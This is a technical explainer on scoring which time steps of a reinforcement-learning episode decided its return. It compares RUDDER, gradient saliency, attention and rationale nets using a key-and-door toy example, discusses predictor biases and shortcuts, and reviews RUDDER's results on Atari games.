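# Finding the time steps that decide a reinforcement learning return with RUDDER, saliency, attention and rationale nets

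## Explaining a return by its time steps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience how to act in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent may receive a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can be random, for example choosing "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3 in a given state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading its weights.

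One complete run of the agent is an episode. The return of an episode of T steps is the sum of its rewards,

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T,$$

and training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, the average over many episodes. (Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor. The examples here leave it out.)

Many tasks have a delayed reward, which arrives long after the actions that led to it. A chess program, for example, receives a 1 or 0 after the last move, and that number is its only feedback on all the moves in the game. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces this credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky's work of 1961 and defines it as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

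An agent needs some answer to that problem to learn at all. People who use or build agents also want an answer so they can see where an agent went wrong when it loses. One way to find out is to record many episodes, train a model, called a return predictor, to predict the return from the recorded states and actions, and then work out which steps its prediction depends on. This gives each time step a score, called its step importance.

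### Explaining an action and explaining a return

Most research on explaining agents looks at a single moment, such as why an agent moved its paddle up on one frame of Pong. The usual explanation is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the frame to show which pixels led to the action. This section is about which steps of the game led to the win or the loss. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with Pong. Just after the agent has hit the ball toward its opponent, it can move at random for a few steps without affecting the game. When the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, a random move will probably lose the point. A saliency map could explain the agent's action well at either moment, but it would not show that only the second moment mattered.

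Far fewer papers explain sequences of steps than single actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or one action. Only 13 deal with sequences, while saliency maps of single actions alone account for 32. Only some of these 13 pick out the important elements of a given sequence, and most of the others construct alternative sequences for comparison.

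Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also distinguish "feature-level" from "state-level" explanation. They divide the state-level methods into those that learn from previously recorded episodes and those that interact with the environment while they learn. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) introduced a method in the first group, the Deep State Identifier, which predicts returns from videos of episodes and then uses masks to find the critical states. Cheng, Yu and Xing criticize the first group because its explanations depend heavily on the quality of the recordings and reveal little about states that never occur in them. All three also worked on StateMask, which belongs to the second group, so they are not neutral. Their criticism still seems right, and it applies to every method that starts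 from a return predictor trained on previously recorded episodes.

### Where the four methods come from

In their 2021 paper *EDGE*, Guo, Wu and colleagues set out the problem in the form used here. They assumed access to an agent's states, actions and rewards, but not to its policy or value network. They wanted to find the K steps in each recorded episode that contributed most to what they call the final reward. They proposed a model, also named EDGE, and needed something to compare it with.

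They saw two ways to get step scores from existing tools. The first is to train an ordinary recurrent network, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward, and to explain it afterwards. That gives a post-hoc explanation. They chose two methods of this kind:

- RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, designed to speed up learning from delayed rewards, predicts the return at every step and credits each step with the change in the prediction.
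- Gradient saliency measures how strongly the predicted return responds to a small change in the input at each step.

The second way is to train a self-explaining model, with a part inside it that people can read as the explanation. Again they took two:

- A recurrent network with attention learns a weight for every step while it learns to predict, and the weights serve as the scores.
- A rationale net has one network that selects some of the steps and another that predicts the return from the selection.

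Guo and colleagues chose the four methods partly by elimination. They excluded methods that perturb the input because researchers had built them mainly for image networks. They also excluded self-explaining models that give no importance scores, cannot handle sequences, or need correct explanations for training. None of the four remaining methods was originally designed to explain agents, which is relevant when judging their poor results on that task.

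All four give local explanations: each episode gets its own scores. The main version of EDGE gives a global explanation, with one score for step 1, one for step 2 and so on, the same for every episode of the agent. That can only work well if step 40 plays roughly the same part from one episode to the next. (The words have another use in this literature. Saulières reports a convention in which a local explanation covers one choice of action and a global one covers the policy as a whole.)

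### The key-and-door example

A five-step toy episode allows a numerical comparison of the methods. At step 2 the agent picks up a key with probability 0.5. At step 4 it opens a door with probability 0.8 if it has the key, and never without it. The return is 1 if the door opens and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both probabilities come from the agent's policy, which sometimes fails to take the right action. The agent's actions at steps 1, 3 and 5 have no effect. The state includes whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open, and the reward arrives after step 5.

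Tasks with this structure are a standard test of credit assignment. For example, *Breaking Habits* (2025) uses a seven-position corridor with a key at the start and a door at the end, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key.

In the recorded episode that the methods have to explain, the agent gets the key and opens the door. The last column of the table shows what the return would have been if the agent had acted differently at that step, with everything else unchanged.

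| Step | What happens | Expected return before the step | Expected return after the step | Return had the agent acted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walks | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | picks up the key | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | walks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 4 | opens the door | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | episode ends | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why a high value does not mark an important step

Agents often learn a function during training that resembles a step score. It may be the value function V(s), which gives the expected return from state s onward if the agent keeps following its policy, or the action-value function Q(s, a), which gives the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Why, then, train a return predictor instead of taking the K steps with the highest values?

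The third column of the table is the toy agent's value function, since no reward arrives before the end. It is highest at step 5, where the agent has nothing left to do, and tied for lowest at step 2, where the agent had an even chance of ruining the episode. A high value shows that the episode is going well, but not whether this step made it go well or whether the agent can still change the outcome.

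For the same reason, whether an action is optimal is a poor guide to whether it affected the return. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a small task in which the first action alone determines the return. Every later action is then optimal, because no alternative does better, even though none of them affects the return.

The supplement to *EDGE* makes this objection and adds a practical one, that training leaves errors in the value function. In a test, the researchers relaxed their own rule and used the trained agents' value networks, treating the steps with the highest values as the important ones. Those steps did not faithfully reflect how episodes led to their final rewards.

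In the StateMask experiments, Cheng and colleagues forced agents to act at random at the 10% of steps that a method ranked highest, and measured how far the winning rate fell. In Pong, it fell by 0.40 percentage points when steps were chosen by their value and by 84.90 when they were chosen with StateMask. Their explanation is that a value function tends to give similar outputs over consecutive states, so it hardly separates one step from the next. In the strategy game StarCraft II, however, choosing the steps with the highest values lowered the winning rate by 77.33 points, close to the 83.00 points for StateMask and more than the 70.00 points for EDGE. A high value is therefore sometimes, but not reliably, a sign that a step is important.

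This objection applies to the level of the value function, not to differences between values. LazyMDP, a method included in the same experiments, scores a state by the gap between the best action's Q-value and the average Q-value over actions. If the average is taken over the toy agent's own policy, the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 at step 2, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 at step 4, and zero everywhere else, which is a sensible ranking. In Pong, the agent lost 36.17 points when the gap was used to choose the steps, compared with 0.40 when the plain value was used.

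### Three things a step score can mean

If a method gives the key step a score of 0.4, that score could mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement over these methods comes from confusing them.

The score may describe what the return predictor used. Suppose a predictor receives the whole episode but has learned to use only whether the door is open at step 5, and it predicts every return correctly. An accurate explanation of this predictor gives all the importance to step 5 and none to the key, because the key played no part in the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem "explaining away", where a late state that already reveals the outcome gets the credit instead of the earlier action that caused it. Predictor faithfulness is how well the scores match the predictor's actual workings (Guo and colleagues call this "explainability").

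A score may instead describe when the outcome became predictable. In the toy episode, the expected return rises by 0.4 at step 2 and by 0.2 at step 4, so the key ranks above the door. These scores depend on the agent's behavior as well as on the task. If the agent picked up the key 99% of the time, the expected return before step 2 would already be 0.792, and getting the key would add only 0.008. The door would then score 25 times as high as the key, even though the agent still needs the key to open it. An outcome can also become predictable at a step where the agent does nothing important. In Pong, for example, a win becomes certain when the opponent misses the last ball.

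Finally, the score could describe what would have changed if the agent had acted differently. The key and the door then get equal scores, however often the agent usually remembers the key, because leaving out either one changes the return from 1 to 0. Repairing or attacking a policy requires this kind of score, but it is also the hardest kind to get. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that Q-values capture a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which is comparatively easy to learn, while inferring causes from correlations alone is notoriously difficult.

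A return predictor learns from recordings, which contain only what the agent did. Editing one action in a recording and feeding it back to the predictor does not show what would have happened, because a different action at step 2 would have led to different states at steps 3, 4 and 5. Finding out requires replaying the episode in the environment from that step. Guo and colleagues do this to measure agent fidelity, the change in the real return when other actions replace the agent's own at the chosen steps. The supplement to *EDGE* reports cases in which scores that explained the predictor well did poorly when the researchers tested them on the agent.

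## Collecting episodes and training the return predictor

Errors in the recorded episodes or the return predictor carry over into the step scores of all four methods, because the scores reflect only what the predictor has learned.

### Recording the episodes

The agent's policy has to stay fixed during the recording. If it kept changing, the predictor would learn from a mixture of agents, and its explanations might fit none of them. Guo and colleagues downloaded trained agents for five games and left them unchanged. One game is Atari Pong. Two come from *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) and run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and in Kick-And-Defend, a kicker takes a penalty shot against a goalkeeper. Guo and colleagues study the runner and the kicker. The last two games are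 small control tasks: CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Pendulum.

Atari games are deterministic, as *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) points out, so an episode restarted from the same random seed unfolds identically. Guo and colleagues therefore varied the seed. They note that similar states still turn up in different episodes, because one agent's games tend to start from similar states and follow the same policy. If near-copies of a training episode end up in the test set, test accuracy partly measures memorization. Removing near-duplicates before splitting the data would guard against this.

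Each record contains the state and action at every step and the episode's return, which is the last reward if the reward comes only at the end and the sum of the rewards otherwise. The choice of agent can change the prediction task. Under the game's original rules, the runner ends with +1000 or −1000, so predicting its return means choosing between two classes. The blocker has three possible returns: +1000 for stopping the runner and staying on its feet, 0 for stopping the runner but falling over, and −1000 for letting the runner through.

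Networks train on batches of episodes, and the episodes in a batch need a common length. The usual solution is padding, which means adding blank steps to the shorter ones. The researcher then sets some episodes aside for testing. The split has to keep each episode whole, because steps from one episode share a return and closely resemble each other. Guo and colleagues used these datasets:

| Game | State | Action | Steps after padding | Training episodes | Test episodes | Target |
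|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 80 × 80 image | one of 6 | 200 | 21,500 | 1,880 | win or loss |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 380 numbers | 17 numbers | 200 | 31,900 | 2,000 | win or loss |
| Kick-And-Defend | 380 numbers | 17 numbers | 200 | 31,500 | 2,000 | win or loss |
| CartPole | 4 numbers | one of 2 | 200 | 29,500 | 4,200 | total reward |
| Pendulum | 3 numbers | 1 number | 100 | 28,000 | 4,000 | total reward |

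### From a sequence of steps to one prediction

An encoder first turns each step's state and action into a short vector, $x_t$. For Pong, Guo and colleagues used a four-layer convolutional network, the standard kind for images, to encode the state, and a learned vector of 16 numbers for each of the six actions. In the MuJoCo games, where states and actions are already lists of numbers, they joined the two lists and passed the result through a small ordinary network.

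A recurrent network then goes through the vectors in order. It keeps a memory $h_t$, which is a list of numbers, and updates it at every step from the old memory and the new input:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \hat{y} = g(h_T).$$

The function $f$ is the same at every step, and $g$ turns the final memory into the predicted return $\hat{y}$. In the key-and-door example, one number in the memory could switch from 0 to 1 when the agent picks up the key and stay there until the door opens. Simple recurrent networks find it hard to hold a number steady over many steps, because every update rewrites the whole memory. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) addresses this with a gate $z_t$ between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. It computes a candidate value $\tilde{h}_t$ and mixes it with the old one:

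$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\,h_{t-1} + z_t\,\tilde{h}_t.$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) mostly keeps its old value when its update gate is close to 0. The older long short-term memory network (LSTM) has more gates and two memory vectors. Greydanus (2017), who wrote the Pong agent's code, chose a GRU for the agent's own memory because it has fewer parameters and performed as well as an LSTM.

Guo and colleagues used GRUs for every method except saliency, which used an LSTM adapted for gradients. The GRUs were small, and in Pong the memory had only four numbers to store everything the predictor carried forward about a 200-step episode. Unlike the other methods, RUDDER predicts the return at every step instead of only at the end.

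For a win or a loss, the output is a probability $p$ of winning, and training usually minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-\,y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A confident wrong prediction costs a lot. For a total reward, training minimizes the distance between the predicted and the actual number.

Training the return predictor takes far longer than explaining an episode. On a server with four GPUs, one pass through the Pong training data took about seven minutes for RUDDER, attention and the rationale net, and 16 minutes 15 seconds for the saliency method's network. Guo and colleagues list 100 passes for Pong, which would take roughly 12 hours for each of the first three methods and 27 hours for the saliency network. Explaining one Pong episode took 0.002 seconds, or 0.02 seconds with integrated gradients, a saliency method that computes many gradients for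 each explanation.

### How well the networks predicted

The next table gives the test results. RUDDER predicts a number even when the outcome is a win or a loss, so its row gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and true values. The last two columns give this error for every method.

| Method | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend | CartPole (error) | Pendulum (error) |
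|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUDDER (error) | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 88.9% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| Attention | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.3% | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Rationale net | 97.3% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 0.035 | 0.03 |
| EDGE | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.00007 | 0.009 |

EDGE had the lowest error on CartPole, but three of the four baselines had lower error than EDGE on Pendulum, although Guo and colleagues write that EDGE has the lowest error on both control tasks.

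The CartPole result is also weak evidence about whether a network has understood the episode. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documentation page, the agent earns +1 at every step, so the return is the length of the episode, and a network could predict it by counting the steps that are not blank. Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing CartPole-v1* describes an agent from the same project that supplied Guo and colleagues with theirs. That agent scores 500, the maximum for that version of the task, with no variation. If Guo and colleagues' agent was equally reliable, every episode had the same return, and a network could have predicted it perfectly without counting, by always outputting the same number.

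### The Pong network that could not recognize a loss

The saliency method's network on Pong has the lowest accuracy in the table, at 88.9%. Guo and colleagues found that, despite this fairly high accuracy, the network was completely biased toward winning episodes and could not recognize losing ones.

A network that always predicts a win is right as often as the agent wins. It would score 88.9% if about 1,671 of the 1,880 test episodes were wins and 209 were losses. Its accuracy would be 100% on the wins and 0% on the losses, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, would be 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

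That share of wins is plausible given the agent's scores. Pong is played to 21 points, and Greydanus reports an average score of 18.2 for the agent after 40 million frames of training. At that average, the agent wins 21 points and loses about 2.8 per game, so it wins about 88% of the points. It would hardly ever lose a whole game, so the episodes were probably single points. This also fits Guo and colleagues' statement that the only nonzero reward comes at the last step.

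*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, which introduces the Deep State Identifier, reports 21,500 training episodes that were also collected with a Pong agent from Greydanus's code, but only 61% of them were wins (13,158 wins and 8,342 losses). With this mix, a network would have to recognize about seven in ten losses to reach 88.9%, which contradicts the description of the bias. The two groups probably selected or cut their episodes differently, but it is hard to be sure because Guo and colleagues do not list wins and losses separately in their dataset summary.

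Either way, overall accuracy hides the failure because most episodes are wins. The rationale net's 97.3% accuracy could hide a smaller failure. If 209 of the test episodes were losses and all of its roughly 51 errors fell on them, it would have missed about a quarter of the losses. The attention network, at 99.9%, made only about two errors, so it must have recognized nearly every loss.

The bias makes the explanations less useful, because people most want to know what decided an episode when the agent loses, and that is when the network's prediction is wrong. Step scores for those episodes can at best explain why the network predicted a win. Guo and colleagues also noticed that all six saliency methods they tried performed about equally on Pong, and they suspected that the bias was the cause. This would make sense if the output barely depends on the input, because no method could then find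 much to rank.

Reporting the accuracy for wins and losses separately would have exposed the problem. A common remedy is to train on equal numbers of wins and losses, or to weight errors on the rarer outcome more heavily. The Deep State Identifier's smaller dataset, from a grid world with keys and locked doors, has 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures for training.

### Shortcuts

A predictor can be accurate on both outcomes and still rely on something largely unrelated to how the agent played. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) deliberately created a similar problem. They trained networks to imitate an expert Atari player and added to each frame a few "hint pixels" that encoded the expert's most likely action. A control group of networks received random hint pixels. Both groups scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could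 not tell them apart by watching them play. Saliency maps showed that the first group was relying on the hints. These networks chose actions instead of predicting returns, but a return predictor could have the same problem.

Return predictors have several likely shortcuts. Except where a source is named, the checks below come from reasoning about the set-up, not from published tests.

If the screen shows the score, the network can read the result from it. Comparing the network's accuracy with the score visible and with it covered would reveal this. The problem is unlikely in the Pong experiments. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) notes that the usual preprocessing removes the score in most games, and the 80 × 80 images used by Guo and colleagues are the same size as the cropped game area used by Greydanus and colleagues.

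**Episode length.** Wins and losses often take different amounts of time. In the grid-world data, successful episodes last 31.97 steps on average and failures 25.72. A simple check is to train a second model on length alone. If that model is nearly as accurate as the full network, the full network's high accuracy is not evidence that it uses what happened during the episode.

The same data may contain an even easier cue. The researchers recorded episodes from an optimal policy and a randomly exploring one. The successes match the optimal policy's episodes in both number and average length, so the failures probably came from the random policy. A network could then tell successes from failures by detecting aimless movement, without learning anything about keys or doors. Recording both successes and failures from one fixed agent avoids this problem.

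**Padding.** Blank steps reveal an episode's length and can receive meaningless importance scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes how to train transformers on recorded episodes, uses a mask to keep padding from affecting training and mentions the direction of padding as a practical detail. The direction matters for a recurrent network because it must carry the result through any blanks at the end. Putting the blanks at the start places the last real step right before the prediction. Even with a mask, a recurrent network can still infer the length by counting the real steps. For Pong, the Deep State Identifier's researchers made length a less reliable cue by randomly lengthening or shortening episodes by up to 50 frames and filling the gaps with zeros. One can also add blanks to a finished episode and check that the prediction stays the same.

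In Pong, the final images show which player missed the ball. A network that uses only those images would be accurate, but it would put all the credit at the end of the episode because the final images explain away the earlier steps. Hiding the last few steps and retraining the network shows how much its accuracy depends on them. Retraining is necessary because a network trained on complete episodes may fail on shortened ones merely because they look unfamiliar.

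In the key-and-door example, a predictor that receives only steps 1 to 3 does best by predicting success whenever the agent has the key. This is correct for the 50% of episodes where the agent has no key and the 40% where it has the key and opens the door, so the accuracy is 90%. The last two steps add only another 10 percentage points. Hiding them forces the network to use the key, but it may detect the key from the state at step 3 instead of the action at step 2, which would place the credit one step late.

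### Two perfect predictors that rely on different steps

Even if a predictor passes all these checks and never makes an error, it can still be unclear which steps it uses. Let K be 1 if the agent picks up the key at step 2, and D be 1 if the door opens at step 4. One predictor multiplies K and D, and another uses D alone.

| K | D | Share of episodes | Actual return | Prediction K × D | Prediction D |
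|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never occurs | 0 | 1 |

Both predictors are correct in every episode that can occur. They differ only in the last row, where the door opens without the key, which the environment does not allow. If we erase the key from the record of the successful episode but leave the door open, the first prediction drops from 1 to 0 and the second stays at 1. In a faithful explanation, the key must therefore be essential to the first predictor and irrelevant to the second.

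There are infinitely many predictors in between. For any number $c$,

$$f_c(K, D) = D\,\bigl(K + c\,(1-K)\bigr)$$

fits all the episodes perfectly. Setting $c = 0$ gives K × D, and $c = 1$ gives D alone. Erasing the key lowers the prediction by $1 - c$, so the key's importance can take any value, depending on a number that the recordings leave completely open. Collecting more episodes does not help, because none of them will ever contain the missing row. What fixes $c$ is the design of the network and details of its training, such as the random starting weights.

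Training several predictors from different starting weights and comparing their step scores can expose this problem. If the scores disagree while the accuracies match, the recordings fit more than one explanation, and accuracy cannot show which is right. Agreement is weaker evidence that only one explanation fits, because networks of the same design may all tend toward the same solution.

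## RUDDER and the change in predicted return at each step

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards) to split a reward that arrives at the end of an episode and assign each part to the step that produced it. The size of each part is that step's score.

### Moving a delayed reward

Delayed rewards slow down both standard ways of estimating Q-values. Monte Carlo learning averages the returns that followed an action, so everything that happens later in the episode adds noise to the estimate. Temporal-difference learning moves each step's estimate toward the next step's, so information about a final reward travels backward slowly. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting error grows exponentially with the delay.

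The RUDDER paper gives the example of a watch repairer who has to decide whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. The repairer knows the sale price, but delivery costs come later and depend partly on things unrelated to the brand, such as the weather. If the repairer could add the brand's average delivery cost to the repair cost straight away, comparing the total with the sale price would be enough to decide.

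Reward redistribution changes how each episode's return is spread over its steps but leaves the total unchanged. Every policy therefore keeps the same expected return, and the best policies stay the same. This holds however badly the reward is placed, although poor placement can slow learning.

That guarantee is less helpful for explanation. In the key-and-door example, giving a fifth of the return as reward at each of the five steps would also leave the best policy unchanged, although three of the steps have no effect. A good final policy is therefore weak evidence that the redistributed rewards are at the right steps, and fast learning is better evidence.

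Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero after every step. An action's whole effect then appears in its immediate reward, and the agent can compare actions by averaging those rewards. For a given policy, they prove that this happens exactly when the expected redistributed reward at step $t$ is

$$q(s_t, a_t) - q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}),$$

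where $q$ is the action-value function of the original task. This reward depends on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. The usual definition of a reinforcement learning task does not allow that, so the proofs use a wider class of tasks.

### Scoring a step by the change in the prediction

The Q-values are unknown, so RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the final return at every step from the steps so far. Let $F(x_1, \dots, x_t)$ be the prediction after step $t$, and let $F_0$ be a constant prediction before the first step. The score of step $t$ is

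$$h_t = F(x_1, \dots, x_t) - F(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

with $F_0$ as the earlier prediction when $t = 1$. When the scores are added up, every prediction between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$F_0 + h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_T = F(x_1, \dots, x_T).$$

The scores and the starting value therefore sum to the final prediction. If that prediction differs from the true return, RUDDER adds the difference as an extra reward at the end.

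No network can predict every return correctly from the first few steps, because the outcome is still open. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average return of all episodes that begin in the same way. If the network reaches this optimum at every step, then

$$h_t = \mathrm{E}[G \mid x_1, \dots, x_t] - \mathrm{E}[G \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}],$$

which is the change in expected return caused by learning what happened at step $t$. When the reward comes only at the end and the state contains everything relevant to the future, this is the difference in Q-values that makes a redistribution optimal.

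In the recorded key-and-door episode, the prediction starts at 0.4, rises to 0.8 when the agent gets the key, and reaches 1.0 when the door opens. Getting the key therefore scores +0.4 and opening the door scores +0.2. The table also shows the two other kinds of episode. Steps 1, 3 and 5 score zero in all three kinds.

| Episode | Share of episodes | Starting value | Score of step 2 | Score of step 4 | Total |
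|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the key, opens the door | 0.4 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Gets the key, fails to open the door | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Does not get the key | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The reward is −0.8 for failing at the door and 0.2 for succeeding. Failure changes the expected return more because an agent with the key usually opens the door. The expected further reward for an agent with the key is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, as an optimal redistribution requires. The gap between the right and the wrong action at the door is 0.2 − (−0.8) = 1, which equals the gap between their original Q-values.

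The starting value of 0.4 is the agent's average return and is not assigned to any step, so the scores account only for the difference between this episode's return and that average.

### Contribution instead of sensitivity

Before RUDDER, researchers who used return predictors to train agents usually relied on sensitivity analysis, which takes the gradient of the predicted return with respect to the actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues list several drawbacks, including gradients that vanish or explode over long sequences. Their main objection is that a gradient measures how a slight change in an action affects the prediction, when the aim is to measure how much the action contributed to it.

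An input can have a tiny gradient even when it contributes a lot to the prediction. Suppose a network predicts the probability of success as $1/(1 + e^{-z})$ with $z = 20D - 10$, where $D$ is 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed. The prediction is 0.99995 with the door open and 0.00005 with it closed, so opening the door contributes almost the whole prediction. But the gradient at $D = 1$ is about 0.0009, because the curve is nearly flat there.

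RUDDER can also use other kinds of contribution analysis, such as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Integrated gradients adds up gradients between a baseline input and the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output backward through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues preferred differences between predictions because the other two methods use the whole episode to score each step, so a step's reward varies with what happens after it. With integrated gradients, the variance can exceed that of the original task.

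They also argue that subtracting one prediction from the next tends to cancel errors. If the network overestimates every return in the toy episode by 0.05, it predicts 0.45, 0.85 and 1.05, but the key and door still score 0.4 and 0.2.

The argument about variance matters for learning but much less for explaining a finished episode, where using later steps is not a disadvantage in itself. The argument about errors applies to both. However, using differences between successive predictions makes the scores depend on the order of events. If the agent picks up two identical keys and needs only one, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none. The paper also discusses a simpler method, setting one input at a time to zero, which would give neither key any credit because the other one still opens the door.

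### Keeping late states from taking the credit

When the only reward depends on the last state and action, the last state has to contain a record of everything earlier that affects it. Credit can then go to a late state instead of the action that caused the outcome, a problem called explaining away.

To address this, RUDDER feeds the network the differences between consecutive states. The indicator for holding the key is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 after the five steps, and its changes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, so the key appears in the input only when the agent picks it up. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also use a key and a door to explain that the LSTM has to store the pickup and that the reward moves to that step.

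Their argument assumes that the changes at different steps are statistically independent, so no change carries information about what happened earlier. The toy task violates this assumption because the door can open only if the agent has the key. A network can therefore make a correct final prediction every time by using only the change at the door. In the successful episode, it would predict 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1 and 1, so the door would get a credit of +0.6 and the key would get none.

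The loss penalizes such a network only for its errors at earlier steps. Its squared error, averaged over the five steps and all episodes, is 0.144, compared with 0.08 for the best possible predictions. In the Atari version of RUDDER, the error averaged over all steps has a weight of one tenth, while the error at the last step has full weight. With those weights, this term would be just 0.0064 lower for the network that uses the key, so training pushes credit toward the key only weakly.

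A step can also get a score when nothing important happened. An ordinary feedforward network predicts the return separately from each state, with a slightly different error each time. If the error goes from −0.05 to +0.05 while the agent is just walking, that step scores 0.1, half as much as the door. An LSTM is less prone to this because its consecutive predictions use nearly the same memory.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues changed the LSTM to strengthen this effect. They removed the forget gate, which erases memory, and the output gate, which controls what the rest of the network receives from it. The memory then follows

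$$c_t = c_{t-1} + i_t z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is the new content and $i_t$ is the input gate, between 0 and 1. They started training with the gate almost closed, using a bias of −5, which corresponds to a value of about 0.007. Memory and prediction therefore barely move until the network learns to store an event, and most steps score close to zero.

### Results on artificial tasks and Atari games

Each of the main artificial tasks tests a weakness of existing methods. In a grid world, an agent has to defuse a time bomb even though it earns small immediate rewards for running away. In The Choice, the agent's first action determines which of two branches it enters, and later random events add noise to the final reward. In Trace-Back, only the first two of 20 moves matter, and the right pair loses the agent 50 points immediately but earns it 150 at the end.

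RUDDER learned fastest in all three tasks. In The Choice, with a delay of 10 steps, it needed 3,520 episodes on average, compared with 10,921 for Monte Carlo learning and 66,141 for a form of Q-learning. With a delay of 35 steps, RUDDER needed 3,850 episodes, Monte Carlo learning 50,464 and Q-learning 383,422. In Trace-Back, with a delay of 20 steps, two versions of RUDDER needed about 1,050 and 1,160 episodes, while the best competing method needed 35,852.

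These tasks also help to check the scores, since the steps that matter are known in advance. RUDDER probably could not have stayed this fast as the delay grew unless much of the reward had reached those steps. However, Arjona-Medina and colleagues mention that the network's predictions early in the episode were still poor when RUDDER had already solved the task. Training began with the predictions late in the episode, which are easier, and these caused the network to store key events from the start. So the scores can identify the right steps before they accurately measure the change in expected return.

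The Atari experiments compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, with and without RUDDER on 52 games. Agents trained for 200 million frames with three random seeds per game. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and had higher final scores on 29. The advantage is modest. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight.

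The gains are much larger in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 in Bowling, from 616 to 1,827 in Solaris, from 820 to 1,350 in Venture and from 1,616 to 4,770 in Seaquest. In Bowling, where points come only after a turn of more than 200 frames, the redistributed reward appears at the actions that steer the ball toward the pins. In Seaquest, it appears when the agent surfaces for oxygen.

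The researchers also investigated where RUDDER failed and attribute most failures to the LSTM.

| Game | Problem | Final score, PPO alone | Final score, with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | slow learning | 430 | 352 |
| Double Dunk | explaining away | −0.3 | −5.1 |
| Hero | spurious redistributed rewards | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Q*bert | overfitting to the first levels | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | too little exploration | 0 | 0 |

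The remedy for explaining away can fail in practice, as it did in Double Dunk. One possible reason is that the Atari network received the current frame as well as the difference between frames, so it could still predict the outcome from a late state. The LSTM also trained on 512-step pieces and treated the start of each piece as the start of an episode, so it could not assign credit to anything before that piece. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences and that RUDDER may not help when rewards are not delayed.

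In Atari games, the only evidence that the scores make sense as explanations comes from examples, such as Bowling, that the researchers checked by eye. They did not measure how often the highest-scoring steps were the ones that mattered.

### Using the scores as an explanation

To explain an existing agent, one trains only RUDDER's return predictor and leaves out the parts that help an agent explore. One then runs the predictor through the episode, subtracts each prediction from the next, and selects the K steps with the highest differences. The predictor must be trained to predict the return at every step, because a network trained to predict it only at the end may give meaningless values before then.

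The ranking can use the signed scores or their absolute values, and the choice matters most for lost episodes. In the toy episode where the agent gets the key but fails to open the door, signed scores rank the key first, at +0.4, and the door last, at −0.8, although the failure at the door lost the episode. Absolute scores rank the door first. In an episode that the agent wins after a mistake and a recovery, signed scores pick out only the recovery, while absolute scores pick out both.

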